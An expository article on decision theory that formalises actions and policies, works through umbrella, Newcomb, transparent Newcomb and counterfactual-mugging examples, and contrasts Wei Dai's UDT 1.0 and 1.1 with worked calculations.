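# Actions and policies as formal types in decision theory

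## Actions, observations and policies: the basic definitions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Theorists usually represent the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution and its wants as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

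That advice assumes a list of options. An option may be a single act, such as taking an umbrella now, or a rule that covers every situation the agent could face, such as taking the umbrella if rain is forecast and otherwise leaving it at home. The difference is important in the debate over updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and the related functional decision theory (FDT), because both have the agent choose something other than a single physical act.

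### Functions and their values

Let A be the set of actions open to an agent, and X the set of observations it might have made by the time it chooses. An observation x covers everything the agent has perceived or learned, so a longer record is a different element of X. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes A to be finite and X countable.

A policy is a function π: X → A that takes any observation in X and returns an action in A. The expression π(x) denotes the single action that π returns for the observation x. Suppose the forecast is for rain and a neighbour walks past with an umbrella. An onlooker now knows π(rainy) for that neighbour but not π, because a person who always carries an umbrella and a person who carries one only when rain is forecast would both carry one today.

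With two actions and two observations there are four policies:

| Policy | π(rainy) | π(sunny) | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | take | take | always take the umbrella |
| π₂ | take | leave | take it only if the forecast is rainy |
| π₃ | leave | take | take it only if the forecast is sunny |
| π₄ | leave | leave | never take it |

π₃ is perverse, but it belongs on the list, since a function only has to return some element of A for each element of X. In general the agent has |A| possibilities at each of |X| observations, which makes |A|^|X| policies. The section *Policies* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, has an umbrella example with three forecasts and so 2³ = 8 policies. The number grows very fast. If a yes-or-no decision follows n yes-or-no observations, there are 2^n possible combinations of observations and 2^(2^n) functions. Five such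 observations already give 2³², or about 4.3 billion policies, whereas an agent that waits to see which of the 32 combinations has come up has only two actions to compare.

When X has a single element, the formula gives |A|¹ = |A|, and each action corresponds to the one policy that returns it. Normal-form games, where a table lists each player's options and the payoffs, are of this kind. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that such a table specifies one decision per player that does not depend on any observation. Their policies are deterministic, like those in the table above, but an agent can still randomise by observing a source of randomness before it acts.

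### Currying

A decision theory T is a function that takes an agent's prior P and observation x and returns an action, T(P, x). Suppose that, according to P, rain follows a rainy forecast 80% of the time and a sunny forecast 10% of the time. Taking an umbrella has utility 70 in any weather, while leaving it has utility 100 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. Let T be the theory that conditions on the forecast and maximises expected utility. On a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella has expected utility 70 and leaving it has 20, so T(P, rainy) = take. On a sunny forecast, leaving it has expected utility 90, so T(P, sunny) = leave.

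If we supply the prior but not the forecast, we get a function that takes a forecast and returns an action. This function is π₂. So the theory that takes a prior and an observation and returns an action can also be treated as one that takes a prior and returns a policy. Logicians and programmers call this rewriting currying, after the logician Haskell Curry. If Δ is the set of priors, a function of type Δ × X → A holds the same information as its curried form, which has type Δ → (X → A).

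It follows that the type of a theory's output cannot settle whether the theory selects policies. T returned π₂ without ever comparing π₂ with π₁. It made two separate comparisons between actions, and π₂ is merely the record of the results. The difference lies inside the calculation, in the set over which the maximisation runs:

- Action selection maximises over the actions a in A, for the observation at hand.
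- Policy selection maximises over the functions π: X → A, and then applies the best of them, π*, to the observation at hand. The agent does π*(x).

Seen from outside, both procedures take in a prior and an observation and give back an action.

### Older versions of the same object

Maps from information to action are much older than UDT. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald treated a statistician's procedure as a function from possible samples to decisions. He evaluated the whole function by its risk, which is the average loss over all possible samples under a given hypothesis about the world. Game theorists define a strategy as a function that assigns a move to each of a player's information sets, which are groups of positions the player cannot tell apart. A strategy therefore includes moves for positions that play never reaches.

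Decision networks, the diagrams that computer scientists use for planning under uncertainty, contain the same construction. A decision function gives a value to a decision variable for each combination of values of the variables that the agent observes first, and a policy consists of one decision function per decision. In the textbook's fire-alarm example the agent has 4 decision functions for whether to check for smoke and 2⁸ = 256 for whether to call for help, hence 1,024 policies. The expected utility of a policy is a sum over possible worlds ω:

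E(U | π) = Σ u(ω) · P(ω), over all ω that satisfy π

A world ω satisfies π if every decision in ω is the one π returns given what the agent observes there. P(ω) is the product of the probabilities of the chance events only. If half of all forecasts are rainy, π₂ in the umbrella case has an expected value of ½ × 70 + ½ × 90 = 80.

Terminology varies between fields. MacDermott and colleagues call the function for a single decision a "decision rule", and they use that term and "policy" more or less interchangeably when there is only one decision. In *Causality*, an economist's account of cause and effect, Schenone (2017) uses "policy" in an unrelated sense, to mean a choice of which variables to force to which values.

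### Acts in Savage and Jeffrey

The word "act" is a worse trap, because in one of the classic theories an act is also a function. Leonard Savage, whose theory of 1954 is the standard one in economics, started from states of the world, which the agent does not control, and outcomes, which it cares about. An act is any function f from states to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of going for a stroll without an umbrella, which assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. The expected utility of an act is

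U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), over all states s

A Savage act maps states to outcomes, whereas a policy maps observations to actions. States include facts that the agent never learns, such as this afternoon's weather, and outcomes are things that happen to the agent. If the state settles what the agent observes, each policy π induces a Savage act: in state s the agent observes some x, does π(x), and gets the resulting outcome. But many Savage acts are not induced by any policy. Suppose there are four states (rain or no rain, with either forecast) and four outcomes (rain or no rain, with or without the umbrella). There are 4⁴ = 256 functions from states to outcomes, and the four policies for taking the umbrella based on the forecast induce only four of them. Some of the others assign an outcome with rain to a state without rain, which nobody could choose to bring about, yet Savage's theorem requires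 preferences over all 256.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 dispenses with the separation of states, acts and outcomes. Everything is a proposition, and an act is a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. The desirability of a proposition p averages over the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

"I take the umbrella" is then the set of possible worlds in which I take it. In some of those worlds I follow π₁, and in others I follow π₂ and the forecast is rainy, so the proposition does not settle which policy I follow. "My policy is π₂" is another proposition, and an agent able to make it true could rank it alongside the others. Jeffrey's framework therefore does not require a choice between actions and policies, or commit anyone to a particular rule for choosing among options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates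 the framework, which models beliefs and preferences, from the rule that picks an option, and notes that causal versions of decision theory can also be formulated using Jeffrey's propositions.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two rules of choice dominate the literature. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as a piece of news and conditions on it. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action brings about. For an agent that has observed x, they are:

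EDT: choose the a in A that maximises E(U | a, x)

CDT: choose the a in A that maximises E(U | do(a), x)

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The operation do(V = v) sets the variable V to v, removes the arrows that lead into V, and recomputes everything downstream of it. All other variables keep their probabilities. In a causal graph, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. An intervention deletes the factor for V and substitutes v for V in the remaining factors.

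Schenone uses an example to separate the two operations. An analyst bets on whether Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year, where ability affects both education and earnings. Learning that Kane chose to get a degree raises his expected earnings beyond the degree's own effect, because the choice is evidence of ability. Forcing Kane through college has only the degree's own effect, because being forced is not evidence of ability.

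Conditioning on an action of probability zero is undefined, so Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such actions from the maximisation in EDT. An EDT agent that is already certain of what it will do then has only that action to choose from, and takes it however bad it is. CDT avoids this problem but requires the causal graph as an extra input. Some versions of CDT don't use graphs, such as David Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's present acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the different versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

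### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published the standard case in which EDT and CDT diverge, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of past cases has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

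| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. An EDT agent conditions on each action in turn. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the EDT agent's value for one-boxing as $999,000, but this is evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation elsewhere.) Some refinements of EDT, including Jeffrey's ratification procedure, lead to two-boxing.

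A CDT agent evaluates each action as an intervention. The action does not affect the contents of the box, so the probability that the box is full is the same number p under either intervention. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both boxes.

One-boxers defend their choice by its results, since EDT agents nearly always leave as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking two. Some grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but hold that one-boxing itself is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose,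 not to the reasoning behind it, so no one is penalised for being rational. The two sides disagree over whether the probability of a full box may differ between the rows of the table, though they agree on the payoffs and the list of options.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing beforehand that its choice could depend on, so X has one element. When X has more than one element, we must decide how the observation should affect the expected utility calculation. A theory is updateful if it conditions on the observation before computing expected utility, and updateless if it computes expected utility from the prior instead.

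EDT and CDT are both updateful, since each formula conditions on the observation x. Removing x but still ranking single actions would work poorly. In the umbrella case, if half of all forecasts are rainy, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 70 under the prior and leaving it has 55. The agent would therefore take it every day, even though π₂ is worth 80. MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless theory as one that both drops the observation and ranks decision rules instead of decisions.

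## When choosing a policy and choosing action by action agree

In the umbrella case, an agent that conditions on the forecast ends up following π₂, and an agent that ranks all four policies using the prior also picks π₂. Statisticians have long known that the two procedures must agree in problems of this kind. The short proof rests on two premises that some of the best-known problems in the debate over UDT violate.

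### The proof

The expected utility of a policy is an average over the observations that the agent might make:

E(U | π) = Σ P(x | π) · E(U | x, π), over all x in X

This is the law of total expectation, and it holds in every problem. The policy appears in it twice, because a policy could affect both how likely the agent is to observe x and how well the agent does after observing x. Each premise limits one of these effects:

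- Fixed observations: P(x | π) = P(x). Each observation has the same probability whichever policy the agent has.
- Local payoffs: E(U | x, π) = E(U | x, π(x)). Once the agent has observed x, its expected utility depends on what it does at x, and not on what it would have done at other observations.

"Given π" may mean conditioning on the policy or intervening to set it, as long as both premises hold under the chosen reading. The formula then becomes

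E(U | π) = Σ P(x) · E(U | x, π(x)), over all x in X

Each term now contains a single value of π, and no two terms share one. Let π* be the policy that action selection produces, so that π*(x) is a best action at each x. Compare it with any other policy π. At every x, E(U | x, π*(x)) is at least as large as E(U | x, π(x)). Multiplying both by P(x) and adding up over all x preserves the inequality, so E(U | π*) is at least as large as E(U | π). In other words, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima:

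max over π of Σ P(x) · E(U | x, π(x)) = Σ P(x) · max over a of E(U | x, a)

Conversely, an optimal policy takes a best action at every observation x with P(x) > 0. If a policy takes an inferior action at such an x, switching to a better action there, and changing nothing else, raises the policy's expected utility by P(x) times the difference between the two actions' expected utilities given x, so the original policy was not optimal. This argument requires the changed policy to be available, as it always is when the agent may choose any function from X to A.

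Because of this result, finding the best of the 4.3 billion policies for five yes-or-no observations takes only 32 comparisons between two actions.

### A worked example

Suppose that it rains with probability 0.3 and that the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. A dry day is worth 100 without an umbrella and 80 with one. A rainy day is worth 0 without an umbrella and 70 with one.

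The forecast is rainy and it rains with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the forecast is rainy but the day stays dry with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The corresponding probabilities for a sunny forecast are 0.06 and 0.56. Taking the umbrella on a rainy forecast therefore contributes 0.24 × 70 + 0.14 × 80 = 28 to a policy's expected utility, and leaving it at home contributes 0.14 × 100 = 14. On a sunny forecast, taking it contributes 0.06 × 70 + 0.56 × 80 = 49 and leaving it contributes 0.56 × 100 = 56. Every policy's score is the sum of one number from each forecast:

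| Policy | Rainy forecast | Sunny forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₂: follow the forecast | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| π₁: always take it | 28 | 49 | 77 |
| π₄: never take it | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| π₃: do the reverse | 14 | 49 | 63 |

An updateful agent waits for the forecast before choosing. A rainy forecast has probability 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, so after one, taking the umbrella is worth 28 / 0.38 ≈ 73.7 and leaving it is worth 14 / 0.38 ≈ 36.8. After a sunny forecast, taking it is worth 49 / 0.62 ≈ 79.0 and leaving it is worth 56 / 0.62 ≈ 90.3. The agent therefore takes the umbrella after a rainy forecast and leaves it after a sunny one, as π₂ prescribes. Conditioning on a forecast divides both numbers for that forecast by the same probability, so it cannot change which is larger.

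### Normal and extensive form

In Bayesian statistics, this equivalence connects Wald's practice of judging a procedure as a whole with conditioning on the data. The standard treatment is Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Their decision maker chooses an experiment e, sees its outcome z, chooses an act a, and receives a utility that depends on e, z, a and the true state of the world θ.

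They describe two ways to analyse such a problem. In the extensive form, which is action selection, the analyst works backwards, finding the best act for each possible outcome and then averaging over outcomes to get the value of the experiment. In the normal form, which amounts to policy selection, the analyst lists the functions d from outcomes to acts and compares their expected utilities.

In one example, an electronic component needs adjustment with probability 0.3. An expensive test gives a bad result for 80% of the components that need adjusting, but also for 30% of those that don't. Working backwards, we find that the best response to a good result is to leave the component alone, which is worth 85, and the best response to a bad result is to adjust it, which is worth 65. Good results have probability 0.55, so the test is worth 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76. In the normal form, the function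 that adjusts only after a bad result is worth 76, and the one that adjusts only after a good result is worth 57. In both analyses, the test is worth 76 and should be skipped, because adjusting the component untested is worth 82.

Raiffa and Schlaifer prove the equivalence in general. Their notation already contains fixed observations and local payoffs, so they do not list these as assumptions. The probability of an outcome z depends on the experiment e and on θ but not on d, and the utility u(e, z, d(z), θ) involves d only through d(z). The decision maker can affect what it observes by choosing a different experiment, but the notation excludes any effect of the planned response to an outcome on the probability of that outcome.

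They note that if the experiment is already over, the extensive form takes less work, because nobody has to find the best act for outcomes that did not occur. They also draw the philosophical lesson that Bayesian and classical statistics do not conflict. Classical statisticians compare procedures by their performance in each possible state, and often no procedure is best in every state. A prior supplies the weights needed to choose between them, and because the two forms are equivalent, applying these weights at the start, by conditioning on the data, leads to the same procedure.

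### Counterfactual mugging

A choice that an agent never makes can still affect its payoff, so payoffs are not always local. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, has an example. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

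The observations are fixed, since heads and tails each have probability ½ under every policy. But the payoffs are not local. On heads the agent has nothing to decide, and yet it receives either $10,000 or nothing depending on π(tails). From the prior, the two policies are worth:

Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Policy selection therefore favours paying. An agent that conditions on tails compares −$100 with $0 and refuses, because conditioning removes the heads term, which contains the $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly describes CDT and EDT as refusing to pay and UDT as paying. People agree on both calculations but dispute whether it is rational to pay after seeing tails.

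The coin need not be fair. If tails has probability t, paying is the better policy whenever (1 − t) × $10,000 exceeds t × $100, which is true when t is below about 99%.

The disagreement also does not depend on luck. In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. But once the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and has no effect on the prize, so an agent that chooses action by action refuses either way. A policy of always paying would leave it better off however the coin landed, not just on average.

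When payoffs are not local, the agent's prior has more influence on what it should do. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed No-mega, a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter used a payment of $1,000 instead of $100 and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateful agent that is talking to Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless one needs to know how likely it was to meet No-mega instead.

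Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* says that updating and maximising over policies give identical policies "in normal problems" but may differ in Newcomb-like ones. It also classifies theories by which problems test them fairly. A fair problem for an updateful version of timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT, is one where the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received, while for updateless theories the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any input. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a fair test of updateless theories but not of updateful ones. This classification does little by itself to settle whether the agent should pay, since someone who thinks it should refuse can accept the classification and deny that losing $4,950 in prior expectation is a failing.

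### The transparent Newcomb problem

A policy can also affect which observation the agent makes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full, and its predictions are right 99% of the time.

The payoffs are local this time. An agent that sees a full box gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking two, whatever it would have done with an empty box. But the observations are not fixed. The box is full with probability 0.99 if π(full) is to take one box, and with probability 0.01 if π(full) is to take both. The four policies have the following expected values:

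| If full | If empty | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

Yudkowsky and Soares do not list the four policies. They compare the two possible outputs for a full box and write q for the probability that the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty. Setting q to 1 or 0 in their formulas gives the values above. (For the last of them they print "$110,00", a misprint for $10,010.)

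Under action selection, the agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty. If it is full, the agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 with $0. The agent picks the larger amount each time but ends up with the third-best policy, because two-boxing when the box is full lowers the probability of seeing a full box by 98 percentage points. Neither comparison includes this effect, since each starts after the agent has seen what is in the box.

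The two procedures disagree only about what to do with a full box. The output for an empty box affects neither the predictor nor the payoff from a full box, so the proof still applies to the empty-box case, and the best policy includes taking the extra $1,000 there. Doing so adds $10 to the prior expected payoff of an agent that usually sees a full box, and $990 to that of an agent that usually sees an empty one.

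The two procedures disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. If the predictor is right exactly half the time, the box is full with probability ½ under every policy, so the choice of policy again doesn't affect the probabilities of the observations, and always two-boxing is best. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing only when the box is full is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000, and always two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000. The former is larger once r exceeds about 0.50025.

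MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph in which the policy influences the prediction, and the prediction influences the decision because the agent sees it. CDT and EDT agents condition on the prediction, which removes the policy's influence on the payoff through the prediction, so they take both boxes. An FDT agent does not condition on the prediction and takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues note that a version of CDT that did not condition on the prediction would also take one box, so taking one box does not require FDT's more unusual view of what depends on a decision.

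### Conditions for CDT and UDT to agree

Ranking actions and ranking policies lead to the same choice when the two premises hold. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the slightly different question of when whole theories agree. They point out that EDT, CDT and FDT agree if every correlation between the agent's action and anything else, apart from the output of the decision procedure itself, is due to the action's effects. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the agent follows the forecast, its action correlates with a forecast that the action did not cause, yet the theories still agree about the umbrella.

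A LessWrong contributor proposed a sufficient condition for CDT and UDT to give the same output. It uses the model in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the agent's strategy S is a subroutine. The program that represents the world calls S with an input, and S returns an output. The condition is that all the inputs can be put in a single order such that, in every possible run of the world program, each call has an input that comes later in the order than the one before. This means no run contains the same input twice. Another version requires only a partial order, but the number of possible inputs must be finite. The contributor compared CDT to a compiler optimisation, which a programmer may apply after checking that its preconditions hold.

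Under this condition, an output can affect later inputs but not its own input, so the agent can work backwards from the last input, as in the extensive form. Umbrella decisions satisfy it trivially, since each day contains one call. The component test also satisfies it, because the call that chooses the experiment comes before the call that responds to its outcome. The condition is more permissive than fixed observations in one respect, since it allows earlier choices to affect what the agent sees later.

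In problems with predictors, the condition should count every instance, meaning every occasion on which anyone evaluates the function, and not just calls to one piece of code. If the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem runs S on the input "full", fills the box, and lets the agent look, then that run contains the input "full" twice, and the condition correctly fails. But the predictor might use a different program S′ that always gives the same output as S. The world program then calls S itself only once, so counting only calls to S would wrongly imply that CDT and UDT agree. Dai treats the behaviour of such an S′ as a logical consequence of the choice of output for S, so running S′ should count as an instance too.

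The ordinary Newcomb problem fails the condition for the same reason, since the predictor and the agent evaluate the function on the same input. CDT and UDT disagree about it, even though each action corresponds to one policy. An EDT agent one-boxes whether it conditions on its action or on its policy. CDT's choice depends on where the policy appears in the causal graph. Intervening on a policy the agent had before the prediction can change the prediction, but intervening on the later action cannot.

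Counterfactual mugging is harder to reconcile with this condition. If the coin lands tails, the agent evaluates S("tails") when Omega asks for the money. If it lands heads, Omega evaluates S("tails") to find out what the agent would have done. Each run evaluates S("tails") only once, so the condition is satisfied and CDT and UDT should agree. But CDT refuses to pay, while UDT pays.

One way to rescue the condition is to change what the agent infers from its input. If Omega makes its prediction by running S, the input "tails" occurs both in Omega's run and in the real agent's, so it is no evidence about the coin. A CDT agent that accepts this gives probability ½ to being the instance that Omega is running and ½ to being the real agent. In the first case, the output "pay" causes the real agent to receive $10,000, and in the second, the agent loses $100 by paying. If it cares about the real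 agent's money in both cases, it values paying at $4,950 and pays. The input now has probability 1 under either policy and the payoff depends only on the response to it, so both premises of the original proof hold. However, this is no longer quite Nesov's problem, in which an honest Omega has told the agent that the coin landed tails. The argument also requires Omega to predict by running S rather than, say, by proving a theorem about it.

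The condition has another gap, unrelated to predictors. Imagine a forgetful person who leaves a key in a drawer or on a hook each morning and has time to look in only one of the two places each evening. Finding the key in the drawer is worth 10, finding it on the hook is worth 5 because the hook is less secure, and not finding it is worth 0. "Morning" comes before "evening" and neither input repeats, so the condition holds. The best policy is to use the drawer both times. But if the person expects to look on the hook in the evening, CDT recommends hanging the key there in the morning and then looking there in the evening. Each choice is correct given the other, but together they earn 5 instead of 10. Working backwards would find the better policy if the evening input included a record of where the key was, so the condition must also require later inputs to include a record of earlier outputs.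 The same difficulty arises in a game where two copies of one agent must coordinate without communicating.

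## Updateless decision theory: from choosing an output to choosing a function

Dai's first version of UDT, from 2009, is updateless but selects actions. In February 2010 he described a coordination game that this version apparently could not win, and proposed a second version that selects policies. The two versions are now called UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1.

### The 2009 proposal

The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a program with source code S. It receives a string X and must return a string Y. To choose Y, it considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

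The choice of Y can also affect programs that don't call S or an exact equivalent of it. For example, a program might contain a subroutine that always returns the first bit of whatever S returns, or one that matches S on only some inputs.

To connect these computations with the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program it lives in, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, … and a utility function U over their execution histories. An execution history is a complete record of how a program runs. In the simplest case, what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in the others, and its utility is a weighted sum:

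U(E₁, E₂, …) = Σ pr(Pᵢ) · uᵢ(Eᵢ), over all programs Pᵢ

The weights pr(Pᵢ) serve as a prior. Dai's general form also covers preferences that do not separate in this way, such as wanting an event to happen in at least one of the programs.

An agent with limited computing power often cannot deduce how a program would run. Dai therefore gave it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to execution histories for each output the agent might return. He did not explain how this subroutine works, and described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. A second open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

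### One output for one input

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the proposal more formally. He writes X for the input received and Y for a possible output, which are an observation x and an action a in the notation used so far. E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of an output is

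EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), over all E

UDT 1.0 returns the output Y with the highest value. It maximises only over outputs for the one input the agent has received, so it selects an action.

In the formula, X specifies which of the algorithm's outputs we are supposing to be Y. The agent does not update on X, so the sum still includes execution histories in which nobody calls S with input X. The agent can ignore those histories if the choice of Y doesn't affect them, because they then add the same amount to the value of every output. In counterfactual mugging, the choice does affect them, so the agent has to take them into account.

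In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella on a rainy forecast contributed 28 to a policy's expected utility and leaving it contributed 14. On the input "rainy", UDT 1.0 therefore values taking it at 28 + c and leaving it at 14 + c, where c is what the agent expects to gain from days with a sunny forecast. Because c is added to both options, it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent takes the umbrella. On the input "sunny", taking it contributes 49 and leaving it contributes 56, again with a constant added to both, so the agent leaves it at home. UDT 1.0 can respond differently to the two forecasts because supposing that S returns "take" on a rainy forecast doesn't determine what S returns on a sunny one.

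Dai has a similar example with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. What it announces after one red ball affects only the runs that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. Announcing 4/9 therefore gives the highest average score, and it is also what the agent would announce if it conditioned on the first draw. An agent that chooses every announcement this way gets a total of −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, in whatever order the balls come out, while one that always announces ½ gets −10.

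Even in 2009, Dai sometimes described the agent as searching over functions. He suggested that S could approximate the right announcements for the urn by generating random functions from past draws to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping a good one. In a comment on his post, he considered an algorithm that returns the entry for X from an imagined giant lookup table in which its creator has written an optimal output for every input. Such a table is a policy. Dai later explained that he had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would somehow produce the best function overall.

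### Two copies with different numbers

The game that changed his mind has two copies of one agent. The first copy receives the number 1 and the second receives 2. Each returns A or B without communicating with the other. If the outputs differ, each copy earns $10. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Both copies care about the total, so differing outputs have a utility of 20. The copies know all of this, including the program that represents the game, which evaluates S(1) and S(2) and compares the results.

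In this game, the value of returning A on input 1 depends on what S returns on input 2, so payoffs are not local. The proof that action selection finds the best policy therefore does not apply.

Consider the copy that has received the number 1. Let q be the probability, according to M, that S(2) is B if S(1) is A, and let r be the probability that S(2) is A if S(1) is B. Then

EU₁(A) = 20q

EU₁(B) = 20r

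The copy has a reason to prefer one output only if q and r differ. But swapping A and B throughout leaves the game unchanged, so any reason to give q a particular value is an equally good reason to give r the same value. If the copy is certain the other will match its output, both outputs are worth 0. If it thinks the other is equally likely to return either letter, both are worth 10. The second copy is in the same position. If S breaks ties by returning the alphabetically first letter, both copies return A and earn nothing.

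An M that assigns unequal probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that on either input, M assigns probability 0.6 to the other copy returning B, whatever this copy does. Returning A is then worth 12 and returning B is worth 8, so both copies return A. Each copy believed the other would probably return B, and both were wrong because both acted on that belief.

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong in games where one policy is clearly best. Suppose we toss a coin, show the agent how it landed, and let it choose between $10 and $20. We also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 however the coin lands. But suppose the agent assigns probability p to choosing $10 in the simulation, whatever it chooses in reality. Then the expected payoff is 10p dollars for choosing $10 and 20(1 − p) dollars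 for choosing $20, so the agent chooses $10 whenever p is above 2/3. An agent that is confident it would choose $10 on heads therefore has a good reason to choose $10 on tails, and vice versa.

### Choosing the function first

Under UDT 1.1, an agent that receives an input puts it aside. It goes through every function from inputs to outputs that it could implement, and works out how the world programs would run under each one. In the game with two copies there are four:

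| Function | f(1) | f(2) | Utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 | loses |
| AB | A | B | 20 | wins |
| BA | B | A | 20 | wins |
| BB | B | B | 0 | loses |

In McAllister's notation, M now takes a function f in place of an input and an output, and the expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), over all E

The agent finds the function f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X), where X is its input. The search does not use X, so an agent that remembers f* only has to look up its answers to later inputs.

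AB and BA are tied, so the agent needs a way to break ties, and both copies must break them the same way. If the first copy chose AB and the second chose BA, both would return A. But the copies run the same code and have not yet used their numbers, so nothing in the search distinguishes them. If the rule is to take the function that comes first alphabetically, both choose AB. The first copy then looks up f*(1) and returns A, while the second looks up f*(2) and returns B.

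The agent must break the tie between functions rather than between outputs. Suppose an agent instead assigns each output the value of the best function that returns it on the current input. On input 1, AB returns A and BA returns B, so both outputs are worth 20, and an alphabetical rule selects A. On input 2, BA returns A and AB returns B, so the outputs tie again and the rule selects A. The agent outputs A on both inputs and so earns nothing, even though it considered all four functions.

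There is a simple way to relate the two versions. Suppose the agent's choices affect the world only through the function it implements, and let Q(f | f(X) = Y) be the probability it gives to implementing f if it returns Y on input X. The expected utility that UDT 1.0 assigns to an output is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ Q(f | f(X) = Y) · EU(f), over all f

UDT 1.0 chooses an output for one input by averaging over what the agent might do on the others, whereas UDT 1.1 chooses the outputs for all inputs together. In the coin example, UDT 1.0 may assign a high probability to a function that takes $10 on the other side of the coin, in which case its best choice is to take $10 on this side too. UDT 1.1 compares all four functions and chooses to take $20 on both sides, which is worth $20. Taking $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the other two functions are worth nothing. If there is only one possible input,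 the average has a single term and the two versions are equivalent.

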